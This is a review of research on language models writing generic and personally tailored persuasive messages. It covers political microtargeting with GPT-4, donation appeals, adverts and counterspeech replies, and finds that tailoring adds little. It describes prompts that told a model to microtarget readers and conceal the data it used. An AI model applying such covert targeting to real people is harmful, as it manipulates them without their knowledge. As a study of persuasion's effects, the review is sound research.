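# General and Personally Tailored Persuasion by Language Models

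## What makes a message specific and how its effect is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write persuasive messages to many people at once. Marketing teams and political campaigns already use them for this, and researchers have had them argue for causes such as vaccination, carbon taxes and charitable donations.

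A persuader (the party trying to change a mind, here usually a model) can make the same case to everyone or tailor it to the persuadee, the person being persuaded. Campaigners tailored messages by hand long before computers. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes how Harry Truman sent observers ahead to each stop on his 1948 railway tour to find out what worried people there. The modern form is microtargeting, in which a political or commercial campaign uses stored data about individuals to decide what each one sees. It became notorious after the 2016 American elections, when the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim adverts at particular kinds of voter. Writing a separate version for every recipient used to take more labour than a campaign could pay for, but a language model does it in seconds.

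Experiments disagree about whether separate versions of a message persuade better than one good message for everybody. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what experimenters counted as a personalised message and what they compared it with.

### Fitted, responsive or full of evidence

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has not seen a dentist for four years, and a model's task is to get her to book a check-up.

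Profile personalisation means fitting a message to stored facts about a person, who doesn't have to say anything for it to happen. For example, a model might have a file on a woman that includes her age, her two small children and her night shifts at a hospital. Its message could mention that a doctor's surgery near her work has appointments at half past seven in the morning, just as her shift ends.

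Suppose instead that the model has no file on the patient, but she tells it in a chat that her last filling hurt and that she has dreaded the dentist's chair ever since. It replies that she can ask for a numbing gel before the injection and agree with the dentist on a hand signal that means stop. The model is responsive in this case because it addresses what she has said. This literature would call her fear of pain a concern, meaning something she cares about and uses to judge arguments.

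In another case, the model has no information about her and she says nothing. It sends a page on what a check-up and a root canal cost, how decay reaches the nerve, and what a dentist can do before it gets there. The page is very specific about teeth and has high information density, meaning that it makes many claims a reader could check, but nothing in it is specific to her.

A message can have any of these without the others. "As a busy mother, you deserve a healthy smile" uses the file but contains no fact about dentistry. "Lots of people dread it, and you can always walk out" answers her fear with hardly any evidence. In practice they occur together, and a chat that addresses her fear will usually also give her several facts. If the chat works better than a leaflet, the reason could be that it answered her fear or that it gave her those facts.

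The term "personalisation" is commonly used for messages that are made specific in different ways. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, discusses two examples under that heading: political messages that GPT-4 wrote from profiles of up to nine personal attributes, and conversations in which GPT-4 argued with people about their own conspiracy beliefs. The conversations relied mainly on what the person had said, and they also contained a lot of evidence.

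### When tailoring can pay

Let *t*(*i*, *m*) be the number of points by which message *m* moves person *i* on a scale from 0 to 100, say of willingness to see a dentist. A persuader who must send everyone the same thing does best with the message that has the highest average effect:

best generic message = max over *m* of [ average over *i* of *t*(*i*, *m*) ]

A persuader who somehow knew everybody's responses in advance would send each person whatever moves that person most:

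perfect tailoring = average over *i* of [ max over *m* of *t*(*i*, *m*) ]

Perfect tailoring gives each person the message that moves them most, so its average effect is at least as large as that of the best generic message. The two effects are equal when the same message is best for everyone.

Tailoring therefore helps only if people differ in which message persuades them most and the persuader can tell which message works best for whom. People also differ in how easily they are persuaded, which is easy to confuse with the first difference but doesn't make tailoring useful. Suppose a message about cost moves one group 5 points and another 3, while a message about pain moves the first group 4 points and the second 2. The first group is easier to persuade, but the cost message works better for both groups, so tailoring has no advantage.

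Now suppose that half the population avoids the dentist because of the cost and half because of the pain, and that the messages work like this:

| | Message A (cost) | Message B (pain) |
|---|---|---|
| People who worry about cost | 4 points | 2 points |
| People who worry about pain | 2 points | 4 points |

Sending either message to everyone yields an average of 3 points, and perfect tailoring yields 4. A persuader who sorts people correctly with probability *p* averages 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 3.4 points at 70% accuracy and 2.8 at 40%. A persuader with 40% accuracy, perhaps because of a stereotype that is wrong more often than not, would have done better to send everyone the same message.

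The break-even accuracy in this example is 50% only because the groups are the same size. If 80% of people worry about cost, message A alone yields 3.6 points, and tailoring beats it only if the persuader sorts people with more than 80% accuracy. As people become more alike, tailoring requires more accurate sorting and can gain less over a single message.

Profile personalisation and responsiveness also overlap here. A model that has only the woman's file has to guess whether she worries about cost or pain, but in a chat it can ask her.

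Noels and colleagues make a related point about the disappointing results in the literature. A persuader who can personalise has every option a generic persuader has, and more, so they think it fairly unhelpful to ask whether personalisation *can* help, and would rather ask which method helps and by how much. This is correct about the best possible result, and it restates the inequality above. But an actual model with an actual profile may do much worse than the best possible result, and worse than the generic message too.

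### Tailored compared with what

The same example shows how much the measured effect depends on the comparison. A perfectly tailored message moves people 4 points more than no message, 2 points more than a mismatched message (the one meant for the other group), and 1 point more than the best generic message. An experimenter could truthfully publish any of these numbers as the effect of a tailored message.

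The 4 points are the persuasive effect, the average difference between people who got the message and a control group. A generic message would have produced most of that effect. The 1 point is the personalisation effect, which is the persuasive effect of the tailored message minus that of the generic one. To isolate it, the same model has to write both messages under the same instructions, apart from the personal data. If a model writes the tailored message and a person writes the generic one, the measured difference may partly reflect who wrote each message.

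Psychologists have long compared matched messages with mismatched ones, but this comparison is misleading because a mismatched message may do harm. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) measured the harm and the benefit separately. They showed 1,101 Americans, spread evenly across the political spectrum, one of three adverts for an invented organisation that works to reduce crime and improve relations between police and residents. One advert stressed liberal goals, one stressed conservative goals, and one was politically neutral. Based on the reported coefficients, strongly liberal readers thought about 0.2 standard deviations better of the organisation after the liberal advert than after the neutral one, and about 1.3 standard deviations worse of it after the conservative one. Without the neutral advert, the experiment would have shown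 a matching effect of more than 1.5 standard deviations, even though only about a seventh of it came from matching. For strongly conservative readers, the gain from the conservative advert was about 0.35 standard deviations and the loss from the liberal one was about 0.75.

These adverts stated their politics openly, so the mismatch probably bothered recipients more than a slightly wrong guess about their personality would. But the problem is general, and it also applies to false personalisation, which means tailoring a message to traits the recipient does not have. Experimenters have tried this in donation appeals, among other places.

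*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) makes all of these comparisons in one experiment. It used GPT-4 to write messages targeted to the reader's real attributes, messages targeted to wrong attributes, and untargeted messages, and it included a control group. Every kind of message persuaded people relative to the control group, but the accurately targeted messages had no advantage over the untargeted ones. Comparing the targeted messages only with the control group would therefore have made microtargeting seem to work.

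### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

Experimenters also differ in what they count as success. They may measure rated persuasiveness (whether our non-patient calls the message convincing), attitude change (whether her willingness to see a dentist rises, say from 40 to 46), or behaviour (whether she turns up for a check-up). Any one of these could easily happen without the others. For example, she might find the message convincing and still not go.

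In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) caution that ratings may overstate persuasion, since people may give the answer that looks good or respond to a situation they only imagine. Of the 12 results they pooled, eight were measures of attitudes or agreement, two were ratings of effectiveness and one was a stated intention. Only one measured behaviour, by recording whether people taking a quiz chose the answer the persuader urged.

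A persuasiveness rating can easily be mistaken for evidence of a changed mind. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate political adverts on a five-point scale of perceived persuasiveness. They then simulated 100,000 responses, used the midpoint of the scale as the cut-off, and estimated that matching an advert's style to the reader's personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That figure counts people whose rating of an advert crosses the midpoint, and how many of them would change their view of the policy, or their vote, is unknown.

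### How many people a test needs

Suppose an experimenter does measure attitude change, and that the true personalisation effect is 0.4 points out of 100. This is what sorting people with 70% accuracy gained in the dentist example, and it is close to the 0.43 points that turned up in the largest experiment on the subject, with about 77,000 participants. For two groups of equal size, a 5% significance threshold and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the standard formula is:

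people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is ordinary for a 100-point scale, the experimenter needs about 61,000 people in each group. Asking the same question before the message helps, because the earlier answer accounts for much of the spread in the later one. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier one reduces the standard deviation from 25 to 15, and the experimenter needs only about 22,000 people per group.

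Detecting the full 4-point effect of a tailored message against no message takes only about 610 people per group at the larger standard deviation. So a study can be large enough to show that tailored messages persuade but a hundred times too small to detect whether the tailoring contributed.

With 300 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 5.7 points, which is more than the whole effect of the perfectly tailored message in the example. If such a study finds no significant benefit from tailoring, the true benefit could be zero or a couple of points. Any significant benefit it does find is probably an overestimate, because a small true effect reaches significance only in samples that exaggerate it.

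### What psychologists expected, and an estimate from 2023

Psychologists had reasons to hope for more than 0.4 points. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. People on the central route think the arguments through, while those on the peripheral route rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems expert or attractive. Which route they take depends on whether they are willing and able to think about the matter, and personal relevance makes them more willing. A message that mentions her night shifts should therefore get the woman to read on and weigh its arguments. This helps only if the arguments are good, because closer reading also exposes weak ones. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects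 in Persuasion*, found that most research favoured matching but also described cases where it backfired. Argyle and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried both customised messages and conversations meant to provoke more thought, and neither clearly beat a single generic message.

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. Messages that matched people's motives, such as their goals and values, were more persuasive than comparison messages, with a small to moderate average effect (r = .20). Matching on other things, such as age or beliefs about risk, usually has an effect below .10. The advantage of matching motives was largest when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives. It was also larger when experimenters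 induced the motive than when they measured an existing one, and a campaign can normally only measure. Both findings make the .20 less encouraging for campaigns that tailor messages using a database.

Results from political messaging were less favourable to tailoring. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, ran large randomised survey experiments and found that one message could be many times as effective as another for the same purpose, but that the subgroup differences that theories of tailoring predict were unreliable. In the notation above, *t*(*i*, *m*) varied a great deal with *m*, but nobody could predict which *m* would suit which *i*.

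Hewitt, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Adam Berinsky and David Rand measured what microtargeting could gain, rather than predicting it, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), which gives the best estimate from before language models. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people first saw either basic information about a policy or one video advert for it. The policies were an immigration bill (the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021) and a universal basic income. A machine-learning model learned from their answers which advert worked best on which sort of person. More than 5,000 other people then saw the basic information, a random advert, the advert with the best overall results, or the advert the model picked for someone like them.

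The theory calls for comparing targeted adverts with the best single advert, and the targeted ones were about 70% more persuasive. By Druckman's account, they were also about 200% more persuasive than an arbitrary advert. Together, these figures imply that the best single advert was roughly three quarters more persuasive than an arbitrary one. Comparing targeted adverts only with arbitrary ones would have counted that gain as an effect of targeting.

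Targeting on up to four attributes had no measurable advantage over targeting on one, such as party. In principle, dividing people more finely can only raise the largest possible gain, but it also leaves fewer people in each group to learn from. The result could therefore mean either that finer differences hardly exist or that the model could not detect them. The gains from targeting also varied considerably between the two policies. In a further experiment, where the adverts covered several issues instead of one, MIT News describes the benefit as smaller still, and Druckman reports that targeting did no better than the best single message.

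A gain of 70% on a 3-point effect is about 2 points, so even the favourable result could be small in absolute terms. The persuader in that result had also tested every advert on thousands of people, and a language model writing from a profile usually has no such data. The model can invent arguments that no fixed set of adverts contains, but it has to guess which of them will suit, for example, a hospital worker on night shifts, and the 2023 result doesn't show how accurate those guesses are.

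### The 2025 meta-analysis

Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies of persuasion by language models up to May 2025. They screened 112 records and kept seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes in total. On average, the models persuaded people about as well as humans did, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

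The analysis could establish almost nothing about personalisation. Only one of the seven studies personalised its messages. It supplied two of the 12 effect sizes, one with personalisation and one without, and Hölbling and colleagues did not test whether personalisation explained the variation. They also included only studies that compared a model with human persuaders, which excluded any experiment that just compared a model's tailored messages with the same model's generic ones. The pooled figure of 0.02 therefore measures the difference in persuasiveness between models and humans.

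They tested whether it mattered that the model could hold a conversation, which it must be able to do to be responsive in the sense used here. On its own, the format made a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Once they also accounted for the subject and the language model, the models' edge over human persuaders was 0.49 standard deviations smaller in one-shot messages than in conversations, a large and statistically significant difference. However, that calculation fits six coefficients to 12 data points, and they warn that it may be overfitted. Because the comparison is with humans, the difference could also reflect how well people argue in each format as much as how well the models do.

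## Personalised messages to consumers, donors and social media users

Researchers have tested personalisation more directly in adverts, charity appeals and replies to abusive posts. Most of these experiments gave the model little information about each person, often just one personality trait or four demographic facts.

### Early adverts by ChatGPT

A team at Columbia University ran one of the first series of experiments in which a language model wrote personalised messages. They used GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT, which are now several generations old. The four studies, divided into seven sub-studies, had 1,788 participants in total.

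The team mostly matched messages to the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), but left out neuroticism. Their prompts were minimal, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The prompt for introverts asked for an advert for someone reserved and quiet. Participants saw the two adverts side by side, rated on a scale which one they found more effective, and later filled in a personality questionnaire. If matching works, extraverts should favour the extravert's advert more than introverts do.

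Among the first 120 participants, those one standard deviation more extraverted than average favoured the advert for extraverts by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. When 471 other people did the same task, the figure was 0.29. Some of them knew that a model had written the adverts, and others also knew that the adverts were tailored to particular personalities, but neither fact measurably changed the effect.

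In later sub-studies, the team also matched exercise messages to whether people mainly pursue gains or avoid losses, and climate change speeches to moral values such as loyalty and fairness.

| People | Subject | Compared with | Matching had a significant effect on | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | iPhone | Advert for the opposite trait | Preference (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion) | Preference (agreeableness) |
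| 471 | iPhone | Advert for the opposite trait | Preference (same three traits) | Preference (agreeableness) |
| 192 | Sneakers, exercise, climate | Messages for the opposite trait or for other values | Preference (openness, extraversion; loyalty, fairness, authority) | Preference (conscientiousness, agreeableness; exercise messages; purity, care) |
| 192 | iPhone | Adverts for other traits, shown one at a time | Ratings (openness, extraversion); price people would pay (extraversion) | Price people would pay (openness) |
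| 196 | Climate | Speeches for the other political side | Ratings; imagined donation | – |
| 320 | iPhone, climate | Message for the opposite trait or other side, with each person seeing only one | Ratings | Price people would pay; imagined donation |
| 297 | Trip to Rome, sneakers | Generic advert | Ratings and price (Rome) | Ratings and price (sneakers) |

The team counted 20 of the 33 effects it tested as significant and 30 as pointing in the expected direction. But six of the seven sub-studies compared messages matched to the recipient with messages meant for other kinds of people. Their results show that people differ in which message they like best, a condition for tailoring to work, but not whether a tailored message beats a generic one.

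Only the last sub-study tested that. The team invited back people whose personality they had already measured, picked the trait on which each person was furthest from average, and had ChatGPT write an advert tailored to that trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised advert first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a generic one first rated theirs. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was significant. Everyone then saw the other version, and when the team compared each person's two answers, people said they would pay only $58 more for the Rome trip with the personalised advert.

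The true effect may well be smaller than $117. About 150 people saw each version first, and a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation. Both Rome effects were slightly smaller than that, so they reached significance with some luck. The generic adverts came from a prompt that asked only for a short advert, and nobody had tested whether they were any good. Finally, no participant rated a Rome advert written for somebody else, and a prompt that describes a particular kind of traveller may simply produce a livelier advert that any reader would prefer.

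### Appeals written for the right person and the wrong one

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested correct, generic and false personalisation together. They ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, and preregistered their analysis plans. Each participant saw six short posts asking for donations to real cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts, one of each kind, and people had written the other three. Participants divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities, and rated how persuasive each post was.

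The profile consisted of age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity. The model and the human writers of the first experiment worked from the same instructions, which included an extra line describing the audience when the post was to be personalised. For false personalisation, participants saw a post meant for someone who differed from them in all four respects. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

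In the first experiment, 16 people with training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. Correctly personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised the least. Among participants who donated, the correctly personalised posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the money than the falsely personalised ones.

For the second experiment, Caffier and colleagues recruited 164 ordinary Americans, who wrote personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes for the posts that raised the most. This time correct personalisation did beat generic posts on donations, but not on ratings:

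| Second experiment | Correct | Generic | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten-cent bonus donated per post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Rating of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rating of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The gain in donations is about a quarter of a cent per post, or 0.12 standard deviations. This is about as large as the advantage of GPT-4.5's posts over human posts in the same experiment, where GPT-4.5's posts received 13.3% of the bonus and human posts received 10.5%. In the first experiment, the model's posts received 14.2% and human posts received 12.7%.

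Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the writers belonged to the groups they were addressing. This is plausible for the human posts but not for GPT-4.5's, which they reused from the first experiment. Yet the evidence that personalised posts beat generic ones is stronger for GPT-4.5's posts (p = 0.059) than for the human ones (p = 0.15), and neither result is significant alone. The two experiments could easily be noisy measurements of the same small effect.

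They attribute the harm done by false personalisation to readers noticing that an appeal is meant for somebody else and finding it less relevant than a generic one. That fits the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, which were 0.39 points lower when the profile was wrong. Ratings of the human posts barely changed, perhaps because people tailored their posts to the profile less obviously than the model did. The explanation fits the donations less well. Falsely personalised and generic posts raised practically the same amount in the second experiment, and the difference between them wasn't significant in either experiment, for the model's posts or for the human posts.

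Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers with unreliable data to send generic appeals, which fits the condition that tailoring is worthwhile only when the persuader sorts people accurately enough. However, the false profiles in their study were wrong about nearly everything. A real database would more typically have a person's age and gender right but their religion wrong, which would probably weaken a tailored appeal less.

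Comparing matched messages only with mismatched ones cannot show whether personalisation helped or the mismatch did harm. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's matched posts were rated 0.38 points higher than its mismatched posts but no higher than its generic ones, so the whole difference was harm from the mismatch. Donations were 2.7 percentage points higher with matched posts than with mismatched ones, and nearly all of that was a real gain over generic posts. Without the generic posts, both differences would have looked like benefits of personalisation. Six of the Columbia sub-studies have this weakness, because they used mismatched messages as the control and included no generic message.

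In the donation experiments, all six posts competed for the same ten cents, so a donation to one charity often meant less for another. The experiments measured which appeal attracts more money when a reader sees several at once. They don't show whether a charity that personalised all its appeals would raise more in total.

### Adverts for a trait and adverts for everyone

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts written by language models with adverts written by people. It first tested adverts tailored to a personality trait, then adverts based on general principles of persuasion. All the adverts were for an invented phone.

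In the personality experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line adverts for people high in openness and for people high in neuroticism, given only the name of the trait. The human-written adverts came from earlier research. Each of 400 participants rated one advert on a five-point scale, picked a favourite from all four, and then took a personality test. People high in openness rated the model's openness advert at 4.14, compared with 3.71 among other readers, and also reported a higher intention to buy, by a similar margin. The neuroticism advert was not similarly successful, and people high in neuroticism reported a lower intention to buy than other readers did (3.77 against 4.15), though the difference was not significant.

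The openness result compares different readers of the same advert, so it may not show an effect of personalisation. People high in openness may be keener on new phones whatever the advert. To rule this out, Meguellati and colleagues would have needed to break down people's favourite adverts by personality.

People with the matching trait rated the model's adverts and the human ones similarly. When participants chose a favourite, 51.1% picked one of the model's adverts and 48.9% picked one of the human ones. These figures include participants of all personalities, so they measure the adverts' general appeal. The two openness adverts received 58% of the choices.

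In the other experiment, the adverts used no information about the reader. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote the text, an image generator supplied the pictures, and one of the researchers picked the version to use. Each of 800 participants saw an AI advert next to a human one and chose between them. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI advert. The share was 63.0% for adverts that appealed to authority, 62.5% for those that stressed the phone's popularity and 59.5% for those that gave rational reasons to buy it. It was 51.5% for adverts that stressed limited availability, roughly an even split.

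Neither of Meguellati and colleagues' two experiments measured the effect of personalisation, because the first had no generic adverts and the second had no personalised ones. Comparing the two does not establish that general principles work better than personalisation, because the researchers changed the models, human adverts, participants and outcome measure between experiments. They also gave each advert in the second experiment its own picture, whereas all the adverts in the first shared one. They accept that the effect sizes are not directly comparable. The second experiment does suggest that newer models write good generic adverts, which would make a generic control harder to beat than the bare-prompt adverts in the Columbia series.

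### Replies to toxic posts

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges an abusive post and is meant to bring its author back to civil discussion. A model can write one from the post alone or also use the thread and the author's earlier comments. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, compared the two approaches on 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit.

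Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, wrote replies in 36 ways. For the generic version, it received only the toxic comment and a request for a brief, respectful reply. Other versions added up to two preceding messages from the thread, ten of the commenter's earlier comments, or a summary of the commenter's style and interests. Some versions also used a model that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on Reddit discussions or collections of counterspeech. The commenter's earlier comments serve as a profile, while the thread can make the replies more responsive.

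People rated 20 replies from each of seven of the 36 versions. One group of 2,444 raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply, and another group of 2,353 also saw some of the context. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether it would persuade the comment's author to return to the conversation civilly.

Two contextualised versions, both using the original model without fine-tuning, did as well as the generic one or better. Raters who saw no context judged replies based on the thread and the author's old comments to be more suitable and more likely to persuade the author than generic replies. Raters who saw the context judged replies based on the thread alone significantly more likely than generic ones to persuade the author. Most other differences between these two versions and the generic one were not significant. They were probably small, since each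 group of raters was large enough to give an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. An earlier version of the work, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024), reports the same ratings and adds that very frequent social media users thought replies based on the thread and old comments were more likely to persuade bystanders too.

The other four versions scored worse than the generic one on nearly every question, and the problem seems to have been the fine-tuning they all involved. Cima and colleagues compared two versions that received the same thread and the same past comments. Without fine-tuning, every reply contained some recognisable attempt at moderation, such as a request to be respectful. Fine-tuning on Reddit discussions and counter-arguments taught the model to join the argument instead, and 90.6% of its replies contained no attempt at moderation, while 8.6%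 were toxic themselves. The four versions' low scores are therefore poor evidence against using context.

The success of the other two is not very strong evidence for it either. Replies that used both the thread and the author's history were about a third longer than generic ones, and raters may have liked the extra length. Raters also hardly agreed with one another. The standard measure of agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, averaged 0.004. Averages over thousands of people can still reveal a difference, but such ratings are little help in judging whether any particular reply is good. Some of the versions that nobody rated may be better, though. The team chose what to show people partly by automatic scores, and the two successful versions had the worst scores of their kind.

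*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) seems to contradict even this modest success. In this field experiment, 2,664 Twitter/X users who had posted hate speech received a fixed message, a reply that Llama 3 had written for their particular post, or no reply. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of hate speech. Over the next two weeks, the researchers recorded whether users deleted the post, how many more hateful posts they wrote and how toxic their language was. The fixed warnings significantly reduced hate speech. Llama 3's tailored replies did not, and they may have made some users more toxic.

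But the two studies defined contextualised replies differently. In the Twitter/X experiment by Bär and colleagues, the model wrote contextualised replies from the hateful post alone, and Cima and colleagues called such replies generic. The results do not contradict each other, because no one on Twitter/X received a reply based on the thread or on their own past comments. The Twitter/X experiment also varied who wrote the messages as well as whether they were tailored, since people wrote the fixed messages and a model wrote the tailored ones. Users may have recognised the model's replies as automatic, or disliked a stranger discussing their post in detail.

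### Measured behaviour and stated opinion

Only the donation experiments and the Twitter/X experiment recorded what people did. The prices and political donations in the Columbia series were hypothetical, and Meguellati and colleagues asked people which advert they preferred and whether they would buy an imaginary phone. Recording real clicks or purchases requires a field test, such as one that runs adverts on Meta's platforms. The Reddit ratings are even less direct evidence of behaviour, because the raters were guessing how a reply would affect someone else.

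Ratings only weakly predicted behaviour in the studies that measured both. In the two donation experiments, the correlations between a person's rating of a post and the money they gave it were 0.34 and 0.38. In the best-controlled of the Columbia sub-studies with mismatched messages, each person saw only one message per subject. Matching raised the ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay or donate. This result is consistent with the weak correlations, although the prices were imaginary.

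Only the donation experiments measured behaviour and compared tailored with generic messages by the same author. Tailoring raised donations by about a quarter of a cent in one experiment and did not raise them significantly in the other.

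## Political messages written from voters' personal data

Reasonably well-funded political campaigns keep files on their supporters and constituents. According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, these files typically cover age, gender, occupation, education, location, political leaning, past votes and donations. The experiment discussed there, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave this kind of data to GPT-4. Unlike most of the advert studies, it compared GPT-4's targeted messages with its generic ones and measured people's attitudes to the issue instead of their opinion of the message.

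### GPT-4 with a file on each reader

Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that put people's answers about themselves into GPT-4's prompt while they waited. The 8,587 participants were Americans from the survey site Prolific, and they leaned liberal. They first reported their age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The program then picked one of four issues at random. Most participants read an argument of around 200 words for a position on that issue, and everyone answered five questions about it.

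| Condition | Share of participants | What GPT-4 knew about the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | No message |
| Generic | 16% | Nothing |
| False targeting | 10% | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 attributes, all wrong |
| Accurate targeting | 64% | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 attributes, all correct |

For the targeted messages, GPT-4 was instructed to act as an expert in microtargeting, to choose arguments, tone and style that suited the reader, and never to mention the personal details. GPT-4 wrote all the messages in July 2023, so the results come from a model that is now several generations old.

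The next table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points. The 95% intervals in the last column are approximate because they are derived from the published P-values.

| Issue | Accurate | Generic | False | Accurate minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | +1.65 (−0.7 to 4.0) |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 (−7.4 to −1.9) |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 (−5.4 to −0.1) |
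| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 (−2.8 to 1.5) |
| All four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 (−3.6 to 0.8) |

On two of the four issues, the generic messages were significantly more persuasive than the accurately targeted ones. Targeted messages were more persuasive only on digital privacy, where GPT-4 argued against stronger rights. But messages written for a different sort of person from the reader worked equally well there, so accurate targeting can't have been the reason. No messages had much effect on views of renewable energy, probably because nearly everyone already supported it. The difference between targeted and generic messages varied across the four issues more than chance would easily explain (P ≈ 0.004), which suggests that targeting helped or hurt depending on the issue.

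The personal data given to GPT-4 did affect its messages. Messages based on accurate data beat those based on false data by 4.7 points on NATO, a clearly significant difference, and by 1.7 points on average (−0.6 to 4.0). Generic messages beat those based on false data by 3.1 points on average (0.6 to 5.6). Similarly, in the previous section's donation appeals, a wrong profile made the model's posts less convincing, but a correct one did not improve their ratings.

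The comparison with generic messages isn't perfectly controlled, because only the targeted prompts included the rule about hiding personal details. Writing for a particular person without revealing it may make an argument vaguer. The study could have tested this with an extra group that read messages GPT-4 wrote from the targeted prompt with an uninformative profile.

Giving GPT-4 more personal data made little difference. Each additional attribute raised the effect by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Going from one attribute to nine would add about 1 point, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.6. No single attribute worked better than the others. People aged 46 or over responded better to targeted messages than younger people. This was the only difference among the six characteristics that Hackenburg and Margetts checked, so it could be due to chance.

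### Two explanations for the missing advantage

Hackenburg and Margetts offer two explanations. Microtargeting by text may be a weak strategy, or GPT-4 may be bad at it when prompted in this way. In the first case, the most persuasive message is much the same for everyone, so a better model wouldn't help. In the second, the most persuasive message differs between people but GPT-4 can't tell which message suits whom, so a better model might help a lot.

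To support the second, they cite an evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups. They also suspect that training on human feedback teaches a model the most common view in each group. Such a model would write to every Democrat as if all Democrats held the same views, which could make its messages stereotyped or off-putting.

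GPT-4 also personalised its messages only slightly, at least as far as readers could tell. Readers of an accurately targeted message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study messages matched to psychological traits, raised this in a published letter, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that the personalisation was weak. It is hard to know how much this matters, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to make the tailoring obvious.

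Teeny and Matz also argued that simple demographics could be expected to produce a null result and that richer psychological data would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts replied that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have these data. These are good reasons to test demographics, but they don't settle whether psychological data would work better.

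A different experiment could separate the two explanations. GPT-4 would write a hundred messages about NATO for many kinds of people, and several hundred readers of each kind would see every message. If the same few messages worked best for all ages and both parties, targeting would have little to add on that issue. If older Republicans responded best to certain messages, but not the ones GPT-4 had written for them, the problem would be GPT-4's tailoring. It is hard to tell from the existing data, because GPT-4 wrote a new message for each participant.

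The video adverts that MIT News described come closest to such a test, because the program that targeted them had data on how thousands of people responded to each one. Its 70% gain over the best single advert is evidence that targeting can work, and suggests that knowing how similar people responded is more useful than knowing who they are. But the adverts were videos about other policies, so targeting written messages about NATO or China might still gain little.

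Trying a better model or prompt is simpler, but it is informative mainly if it succeeds, because a failure could still be due to the model. Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, took this approach with GPT-4o and 271 participants in Germany. They asked participants to weigh pairs of goods, such as low taxes and a social safety net, or climate protection and living standards. GPT-4o turned each person's answers into a written political profile and used it to argue against their position on four German issues, including nuclear power and a motorway speed limit. The prompt for the generic messages was nearly identical but left out the profile, so the comparison is cleaner than in the American experiment.

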